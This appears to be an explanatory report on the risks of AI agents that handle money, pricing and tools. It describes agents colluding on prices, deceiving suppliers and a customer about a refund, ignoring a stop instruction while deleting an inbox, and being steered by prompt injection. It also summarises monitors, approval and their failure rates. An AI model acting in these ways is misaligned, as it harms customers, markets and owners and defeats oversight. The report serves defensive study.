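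Simulated businesses show what agents do over a longer period. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, of the company Andon Labs, had agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by e-mail and setting prices. The early results mostly showed incompetence, with some agents misreading a delivery date and never recovering. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported a different problem. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 e-mailed its competitors to propose common prices, misled suppliers about rival offers, and told a customer that a refund was coming but did not send it.

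The agents in Fish's experiments could communicate only through prices, but the vending agents had e-mail, and one used it to arrange the kind of explicit agreement that competition law forbids. It could do this because it was allowed to send messages, but its instructions probably contributed too, since Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Nobody ran the same agent with a milder instruction or without e-mail, so it is unclear how much either restriction would have helped.

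### Tests with real money or real flaws

Few public experiments have given agents real funds. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. Four of the six had lost money by the end. The contest lasted about two weeks, and each model ran only once, which is too little to distinguish skill from luck. Because the contest measured profit rather than conduct, it provides almost no evidence on unanticipated strategies. It does show that an agent can lose a large part of its funds while trading exactly as its owner intended.

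Anthropic's Project Vend, which Keppo and colleagues mention as an early case of an AI system with authority over prices, put Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. The pricing experiments might lead one to expect high prices, but the shop's customers could negotiate, unlike the simulated customers, and Claude had no AI competitor with which to keep prices up.

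The largest sums appear in Anthropic's December 2025 tests on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The agents worked on simulated copies, so no real funds moved. Of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, the models tested broke into 207, or 51%. For contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, the simulated thefts totaled $4.6 million. Anthropic also ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 for that search cost $3,476.

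The narrow margin between $3,694 and $3,476 suggests that such searches were barely profitable at the time, and cheaper or better models would widen it. However, as in the espionage campaign, people had asked for the attacks, so the figures measure only capability. They matter to an owner mainly because an agent with access to funds on a blockchain may be able to take more than its permissions were meant to allow.

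### How far the simulations resemble real markets

A simulated market with two sellers and a fixed demand formula leaves out most of what restrains a real market. Real firms use different software, enter and leave the market, and answer to regulators. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, using different algorithms, giving sellers unequal data and adding a fifth seller all reduced prices substantially, which supports part of this criticism.

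Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different instructions. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices almost unchanged, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Some real sellers also have few rivals. For example, a petrol station may compete with only one or two others nearby.

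Petrol stations also provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German stations that had adopted pricing algorithms. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted them. Better pricing alone can't easily explain that pattern, because it should also help a station whose rivals still set prices by hand. However, the stations' algorithms were not language models. Fish and colleagues cite a broader study by Adams and colleagues (2026), which found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Those firms may have differed in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence that the software caused the increase.

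Companies have begun to use language models to set real prices. Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, uses it to price goods sold there. Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to provide large-scale public data. Neither they nor Fish and colleagues report a real market in which language-model agents kept prices high by themselves. The evidence that AI traders learn to trade less aggressively likewise comes from simulations.

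Market surveillance and the law might deter some of these strategies, but the experiments include no regulator, so they cannot show how much. Enforcement is easier when firms leave evidence. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of data between competitors. Two agents that each read public prices share no private data, and may exchange no messages that an investigator could find.

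## Setting permissions before the task starts

Testing reveals some of the ways an agent can go wrong, but no owner can test for every trick an attacker may try. The owner can also set permissions before the task starts to limit the harm a wrong choice can cause. Software outside the model enforces these permissions, so they still work when the agent's judgement fails.

### How an outsider can steer an agent

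A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the documents it processes as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. If a payment agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted in an invoice, it acts with every credential it holds. The bank then receives a valid request from an authorised account, and the attacker does not need a password.

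Mao and colleagues group the threats to payment agents under five headings: the agent's integrity, the authorisation of transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. They also trace 12 routes by which a fault in one part of the system causes harm in another, and consider four of them the most immediate. Injected text can trigger a payment. A tool can return false data, such as a wrong price, that leads to a bad decision. A tool can also alter a payment after the agent has decided correctly. Finally, a compromised plug-in can change transactions unnoticed.

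These threats need different remedies. A second price source guards against false data, but it doesn't help if a tool swaps the account number after the agent has chosen the right one. To prevent that, the payment service has to check that the payment matches what the agent intended before executing it.

Injected text can reach an agent through channels its owner may not expect, including a news feed, a cryptocurrency token's name, a transaction memo or a message from another agent. An attacker who steers a trading agent can profit directly from the trade. Agents with long-term memory are exposed for longer, because text they store in one session may influence a decision in a later one.

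Mao and colleagues built their list from published research, protocol documents and incident reports. The list covers what can happen but not how often, and they describe two of the 12 routes as speculative.

### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a user reading the agent's final reply would see no sign of it. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need to study each target.

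Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn. An attacker who can adapt to the agent's replies over several turns might do better. The models also date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since rerun the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The competition's scenarios include unintended financial transactions.

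The success rate of a single attack understates the danger from a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate is probably lower because the model resists some attacks however often they are repeated.

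The attack success rate also depends heavily on the agent's job. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An owner therefore needs a figure for the setting where the agent will work.

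Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%. Anthropic published these results about its own model in its own software. Dziemian and colleagues also note that attackers who adapt have beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

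Comparable figures for other developers are scarce. VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that OpenAI gave only one score for GPT-5.5, covering one kind of use, while Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. An owner has to assume that an outsider will sometimes succeed, and decide in advance how much damage that can do.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Suppose a payment agent may send six $500 payments a minute, and staff take 30 minutes to notice an error. The company's exposure is 6 × $500 × 30, or $90,000. An owner can reduce this exposure in several ways, each of which changes a different factor in expected harm (probability × severity × blast radius).

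The most basic control is to give the agent access only to what its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. For example, a company could let the agent pay only approved suppliers. This limits the damage the agent can do and makes a harmful payment less likely, because an injected instruction to pay a stranger has no effect. Mao and colleagues recommend tying an agent's authority to a narrow task instead of giving it standing control of a whole account.

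Least privilege fails when a permission allows more than its name suggests. An agent that can edit the supplier file can change a supplier's account number and then make a payment that appears approved. The agent's owner therefore has to consider what its permissions allow together.

Credentials, such as the digital keys that prove an agent's identity to the bank, can also be set to expire quickly. If the credential in the example lasts ten minutes and a person has to renew it, the agent can send at most $30,000 before the credential expires. Short lifetimes reduce the number of harmful steps an attacker can take, especially one who copies a credential to use later. They do little if the software renews the credential automatically, because a misled agent then keeps a valid one for as long as it runs. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper from the Institute for Security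 and Technology (Tang and Saadé, 2026), recommends making authorisation revocable in response to an agent's behaviour. Revocation helps only after a person or monitoring program has noticed the behaviour.

A sandbox with limited network access reduces the damage an agent can do by letting it connect only to addresses on a list. A security agent that can reach only the test network cannot attack another company, and an agent that cannot reach the internet has fewer ways to leak data. But a sandbox cannot stop a bad payment if the payment service has to be on the list. It also fails when an allowed connection gives the agent more access than the sandbox's designers realised, as the package service did in OpenAI's tests, or when someone leaves a connection open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

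A spending cap limits the loss directly. With a daily cap of $5,000, the agent in the example can send ten payments in 100 seconds before the payment service refuses the rest. The exposure falls from $90,000 to $5,000 whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker misled it, by whatever method. A rate cap of one payment a minute would reduce the exposure to $15,000 over the same half hour. Caps are especially useful during an attack, when an agent is likely to use far more of its permissions than usual.

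Caps work less well against losses that build up over days or are spread across several agents. If staff overlook the error day after day, the agent can lose $90,000 in 18 days. If the company runs 20 agents with a $5,000 cap each, a fault they share can cost $100,000 in a day, so the account they all pay from should also have a cap. Mao and colleagues describe attackers who shift a price feed a little at a time or split payments to stay below a reporting threshold. They also warn that many agents may react to the same false signal and move a market together, even though each stays within its limits.

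A cap also delays legitimate payments. If the company's genuine bills come to $8,000 on a busy day, $3,000 of them have to wait. The owner can reduce these delays by setting a higher cap for long-standing suppliers while keeping a low one for new accounts. On a blockchain, a smart contract can enforce the cap, which makes it hard to tamper with. Mao and colleagues point out that such caps are also inflexible, because changing one requires a transaction, which takes time and incurs a fee.

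Another option is to delay payments before they become final, which reduces severity by making more of the money recoverable. If the payment service holds every payment for an hour and staff notice the error after 30 minutes, they can cancel all of them and lose nothing. A delay does not help if nobody checks the payments during it, for instance when the attack comes late on a Friday. Delays also do not suit trades that have to happen at once.

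Finally, the owner can remove irreversible actions from the agent's tools. An agent that can draft payments but has no tool for sending them cannot send one by mistake, unless another tool lets it do the same thing. For example, an agent with a web browser might be able to log in to the bank's website and pay from there.

The same reasoning applies to the key that signs transactions from a digital wallet. Mao and colleagues advise keeping it in a separate service that signs only transactions within the owner's policy. If the agent holds the key, injected text may cause it to reveal the key or sign a transaction it should not, and limits in the agent's own software may then offer no protection. Requiring several agents to sign a large payment adds less protection than it seems to if they all run on the same model, because the same attack may work on all of them.

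### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A misled agent can still do harm within any of these limits. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to stop untrusted text from misleading the agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, traces it to Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads.

Suppose a manager tells the agent to pay last week's invoices to the accounts on file. The planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but never the invoices. It writes a short program that fetches each invoice, has the reading model extract the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the account and sends the payment. A separate interpreter runs the program. The reading model cannot use any tools. A sentence injected into an invoice reaches only the reading model, so the sentence cannot add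 a step to the program.

An instruction hidden in an invoice can still corrupt the values that the reading model returns, such as by changing $500 to $5,000. To guard against this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and checks the labels against the owner's policies before each tool call. A policy might require that the account number come from the supplier file, or refuse any amount that comes only from an invoice.

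CaMeL grants the agent less freedom to choose its method. The agent can still follow different branches of its plan depending on what it reads, but it can't add new ones. An ordinary agent decides what to do next after reading each document, which is when an injected instruction takes effect.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded from the threats it covers. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the drop in completed tasks in such evaluations as comparatively modest.

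Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. Across two models, CaMeL completed 66 of 96 runs (69%) with its policy checks off and 36 (37.5%) with them on. Five attacks succeeded in 622 runs with the checks off, and none succeeded in the attacked runs that finished with them on. Separating planning from reading therefore left less than 1% of attacks successful, and the policy checks that stopped the rest reduced the number of completed runs by nearly half.

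The benchmark may understate the value of the checks, which do not look worthwhile on these numbers. In about two-thirds of its task and attack combinations, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the task would never use. A real attacker who knew the system would concentrate on the other third. The completion rates are also imprecise because they come from only 16 different tasks.

Some of the lost work was never safe to allow. One task asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which lets whoever wrote the file decide how the money is spent. Garby and colleagues built a system that lets the plan mark pieces of untrusted data as trusted before reading them. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs. Both replaced the contents of the file in that payment task with a false payment request. A system that tracks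 only where text comes from cannot distinguish a genuine request in the file from a forged one. The owner can avoid the problem by changing the task, for example by having the agent take account numbers only from the supplier file.

Garby and colleagues also found two flaws that can make CaMeL leak facts about secret data, such as whether an account balance exceeds some amount. They designed a competing system, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but they describe the flaws in enough detail for others to check.

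### When secured agents work together

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent had few tools and ran CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the last agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

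Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that text from a database can never become part of an instruction. They compared three set-ups on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs per model in each set-up.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With separate channels between agents |
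|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each row compares the same model on the same tasks, changing only the restrictions on the agent, so the table is direct evidence that an owner can make an agent riskier by giving it more freedom. The restriction removed nearly all of a large risk for GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.5 showed no risk to remove, at least with these attacks. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability more than caution, since it completed only 28% of the tasks even when nobody attacked it.

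CaMeL reduced task completion by more than the last rows of the table might seem to justify. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Part of the loss arises because the planning model must write its program before seeing any results. Policy checks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues left out when they ran CaMeL, would probably have lowered the completion rate further. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences that filter or rephrase text.

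With a recent model, CaMeL may no longer be worth the lost work for an agent that summarises internal documents, but the benchmark's fixed attacks are weak grounds for removing it from an agent that can send money. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general immunity, because adaptive attackers in large competitions have broken every leading model tested.

Su and colleagues object to relying solely on static access controls and filters, and propose that agents anticipate the consequences of their actions and regulate themselves. A fixed permission that allows a $400 payment to an approved supplier will allow it even if the goods never arrived, while a careful agent might notice the problem. But prompt injection attacks the agent's judgement. Better judgement would make harmful actions rarer, though an owner would still need a cap for when it fails.

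### Hard limits on trading software

Regulators already require limits of this kind on software that trades. The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or give their customers that access. A broker must have checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep these checks under its own control and regularly review whether they work.

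Like a spending cap, the check works even if no one knows why an order is wrong. The rule also gives control of the limit to a firm that could lose money if the limit fails, and requires the limit to cover a customer's orders in total. An owner could copy both features by having the bank or the finance department enforce an agent's cap across every account the agent can use.

The rule does not cover every company that uses agents, such as a manufacturer that lets one pay its suppliers. Brokers choose their own limits, within reason, and a high limit may stop only the largest errors. A limit on order size also does not prevent agents from learning to trade cautiously at other investors' expense, since each order can be small.

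The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. According to the SEC's order, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not linked that account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. An owner who relied on that limit to estimate the possible loss would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 200.

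A broken limit is hard to notice until something tries to exceed it. Suppose an administrator wants a cap of $5,000 and enters 500,000, thinking the system counts in cents when it counts in dollars. The cap is now $500,000. Ordinary payments still go through and nothing seems wrong, but the exposure in the earlier example is back to $90,000.

The owner can include this possibility in the estimate. If 5% of caps fail in this way, the expected exposure is 0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $90,000, or $9,250. Nearly half of that comes from cap failures. A second cap of $10,000, set at the bank and equally likely to fail, reduces the expected exposure to about $5,450 if the two caps fail independently. The failures may not be independent if, for example, the same administrator enters both caps and makes the same mistake twice.

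Before the task starts, the owner can test the limits directly, which takes less effort than adding a second cap. The owner can use the agent's own credentials to try to send a harmless payment just above the cap, pay an account that is not on the list and open a blocked web address. In Anthropic's hacking tests, one attempt to reach the internet from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the open connection. The owner should repeat these tests after every software update, because an update can disable a limit that worked before.

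## Supervising the agent while it works

An agent with a $5,000 daily cap can still send $4,900 to the wrong supplier. To prevent this, a person or program has to judge the agent's actions while it works.

An owner can require approval for every action, require it only for selected actions, or let the agent act without approval while monitoring it and interrupting if necessary. Approval can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, but the agent has to wait for an answer. Monitoring avoids this delay, but the owner can interrupt only after the agent has acted.

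### How much work supervision takes

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action. Reviewing them all would take 83 hours, more than ten people could work in eight-hour shifts without a break. Each reviewer would see about one harmful action a day.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitoring program screens them first. The program catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. Most alerts are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces about 100 false alerts a day.

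| Arrangement | What it can stop | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Any of the 10 harmful actions, before it takes effect | 83 hours |
| Approval of flagged actions | The 9 that the program flags, before they take effect | 55 minutes |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Only what the agent does after someone responds to an alert | 55 minutes |

Requiring approval for flagged actions takes the same review time as monitoring the agent. But when no reviewer is available, a flagged action waits if it needs approval, whereas an agent that is only monitored carries on.

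Preventive limits also reduce the workload. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions inside it. The same reduction would bring 83 hours down to 13. Security teams have little spare time even for those 13 hours. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* puts the worldwide shortage of security professionals at nearly four million.

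### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These high rates don't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer of the 10,000 actions above would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the plans Claude presents for approval, of which users reject 39%. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

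Experiments that plant a harmful request are better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time on average, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, reviewers would stop one or two of the ten harmful actions in 83 hours of review.

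The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the result to support a product change. Still, the drop in the catch rate as prompts accumulated is consistent with fatigue.

People do better when reviewing is their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, and the request does not show what the file contains. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen.

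| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped reviewers but took time to read, and 10,000 reviews with the full log would take 107 hours. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen. The summary also relies on software that traces where a file's contents came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations, and reviewers get no warning of the violations it misses.

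These volunteers were probably more suspicious than a reviewer at work, who might see only one harmful request in a thousand. They also refused 8 to 14% of legitimate requests. A company could not tolerate over a thousand wrongful refusals a day, and reviewers who relaxed enough to avoid them would probably let more harmful requests through.

Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's log faster but also increased their false confidence.

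Approval offers no protection if the attacker has already deceived the approver. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher e-mailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would have had no mismatch to flag, because the request came from the user. Only a limit on the files or addresses Claude could reach would have prevented the transfer.

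### Choosing which actions need approval

If people tire of prompts, an owner can ask them about fewer actions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

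One group approved every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The people asked to approve every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. Those with the screening model let through 46%, even though the model missed none and raised only three unnecessary prompts. In the earlier example, if reviewers approved 46% of the nine real alerts, the company would stop about five of its ten harmful actions.

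The screening model cut the number of prompts by 44%, from 18 to 10, but total time fell by only 15%, from 142 seconds to 120, because people spent longer on each prompt.

The group with standing rules did worst, approving 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Yan cannot say why they approved more, since the three arrangements differed in several ways and late recruits all joined this group. Some participants may also have approved actions because they wanted them. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

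The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A firm that already knows it does not want an agent to delete records should therefore forbid deletion outright instead of prompting staff.

Past approvals are a poor basis for such rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people supervise depends on risk, trust and time pressure, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission could make a tired reviewer's mistake permanent. Such a mistake is already easy to make in Claude Code, where Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

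### Automated approval and its errors

A program can also decide whether to allow an action. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for many users, first applies fixed rules that allow harmless actions such as reading a file. A fast classifier then screens the rest and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check uses reasoning to decide whether to allow it. Anthropic measured how often the system wrongly blocked actions and how often it wrongly allowed them.

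| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of the 10,000 actions, the fast check alone would catch about nine of the ten harmful ones but block about 850 harmless ones. Both checks together would catch about eight harmful actions and block 40 harmless ones. Adding the slower check would spare the company hundreds of interruptions a day but let through roughly one more harmful action.

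The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

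Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, made a more direct comparison. It ran 720 prompt injection attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent. With full access, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% with automated review. The model and the attacks were the same, so this is evidence that removing a check raises the risk. The check could lower the risk only slightly for Anthropic's own latest models, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them without it and none did with it.

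An independent test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from auto mode. It used 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil the request causes harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without approval and 14.8% in auto mode. The test used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so it did not test the version of auto mode that Anthropic sells.

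They say this happens because approvers of this kind read the text of a command without observing its effects. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file defines what it does. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes, and uses a language model to check whether those changes fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the earlier state.

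To test this, they hid harmful behaviour inside tools that users asked the agent to run, and paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command. An approver that could read the whole conversation but not the command's effects allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When the same approver could also see the effects, these rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The added information reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter approver would have prevented more harm only by blocking more harmless tasks. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds.

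Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against an attacker who adapts to it, for instance by writing a tool that behaves well in the trial run. A trial run also cannot show whether a payment is safe, because the account balance falls by the same amount whether the money goes to the supplier or to a thief. The approver therefore needs the supplier file as well.

Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode, even though its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers were clicking through prompts in the middle of other work. A reviewer who handles a few major changes a day, with the relevant records available, may do far better.

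### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask for approval on its own initiative. Claude Code asks more questions as tasks get harder, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that product features may prompt some of the stops.

The reasons people give for interrupting suggest that the agent sometimes fails to ask a question when it should. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these.

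To judge whether an agent asks at the right times, a tester would need to know how many harmful actions the agent stopped to ask about, and how many of its questions concerned something that mattered. The tester can't learn either from the number of questions alone. For example, a payment agent could ask about every invoice over $1,000 and still pay a fraudulent one for $900 without asking.

There is even less evidence on how well it works to tell an agent to ask before acting. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. This incident shows that such instructions can fail, but not how often they do.

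A company could measure how much it helps to instruct its agent to ask before paying a changed account by running the same invoices with and without that instruction. It would count how often the agent pays a changed account without asking and how often it asks about an account that has not changed. Even if the instruction works well, the safeguard still depends on the model to ask. If the payment service holds every payment to a changed account until a person releases it, the payment is reviewed whether or not the agent asks.

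### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

The classifier in auto mode is a language model that monitors another language model. Such monitors can read thousands of actions without tiring, and in the study with 1,053 testers, the block rate did not change with session length. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they misread the same situations, 10% will still get through, and the second monitor adds nothing. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" code changes might wrongly take the request as permission to overwrite shared history. A monitor that misreads the request in the same way will approve the action.

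In Anthropic's tester study, even people and a model overlapped somewhat in what they missed, apparently because the commands that auto mode missed were harder for people to recognise too. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Using a different company's model may reduce shared mistakes, but it does not help when both models lack the same information. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agent and the classifier came from different developers, but the classifier still missed harm hidden in the tools because it could not observe what the tools did.

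A monitor that reads the agent's explanations can also adopt the agent's point of view, as happened to some of the agents METR used to review the Hugging Face transcripts. Anthropic therefore gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's own messages and tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Without them, however, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

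Other monitors read the agent's written reasoning, which can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring. This strengthens the case for also checking the agent's actions, which a monitor can judge without relying on what the agent says about them.

### What an interruption can still prevent

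Once a monitor raises an alert, further losses depend on how long the agent keeps running. An agent that wrongly sends six $500 payments a minute costs the company $3,000 a minute. If the alert comes after one minute and the agent keeps running while a reviewer takes four more to decide, the company loses $15,000, compared with $3,000 if software suspends the agent at the alert.

However, if every alert suspended the agent, the company's agents would be idle for more than seven hours a day in total, since there are 109 alerts a day and each takes four minutes to resolve. Nearly all of that time would be lost to false alarms. Holding only the flagged action avoids most of the idle time. Auto mode similarly refuses the action and lets Claude look for a safer way, and it calls in a person only after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

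An emergency stop has to work even if the agent doesn't follow instructions, since the agent in the inbox case kept going after it was told to stop. Staff need to be able to end the agent's process, revoke its credentials and cancel anything it has queued or handed to other agents. They should also practise these steps, since a hurried fix can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example by leaving a trading agent with only one half of a hedge.

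Somebody must also be able to see what the agent is doing. Anthropic ran its Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, which isolated the agent but also prevented companies' security software from monitoring it. Administrators could retrieve logs afterwards, but by then it was too late to interrupt the agent. Even a complete log may not reveal a leak, because an agent misled by injected text can leak data through an authorised call that looks like any other.

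How much a fast stop can save differs between payments, trading, intrusion and incident response.

| | Harm that a stop can limit | Harm complete before anyone reacts | Which usually dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Further payments in a series | Each final payment | Complete |
| Trading | Growth of an unwanted position | Losses on trades already made | Limitable |
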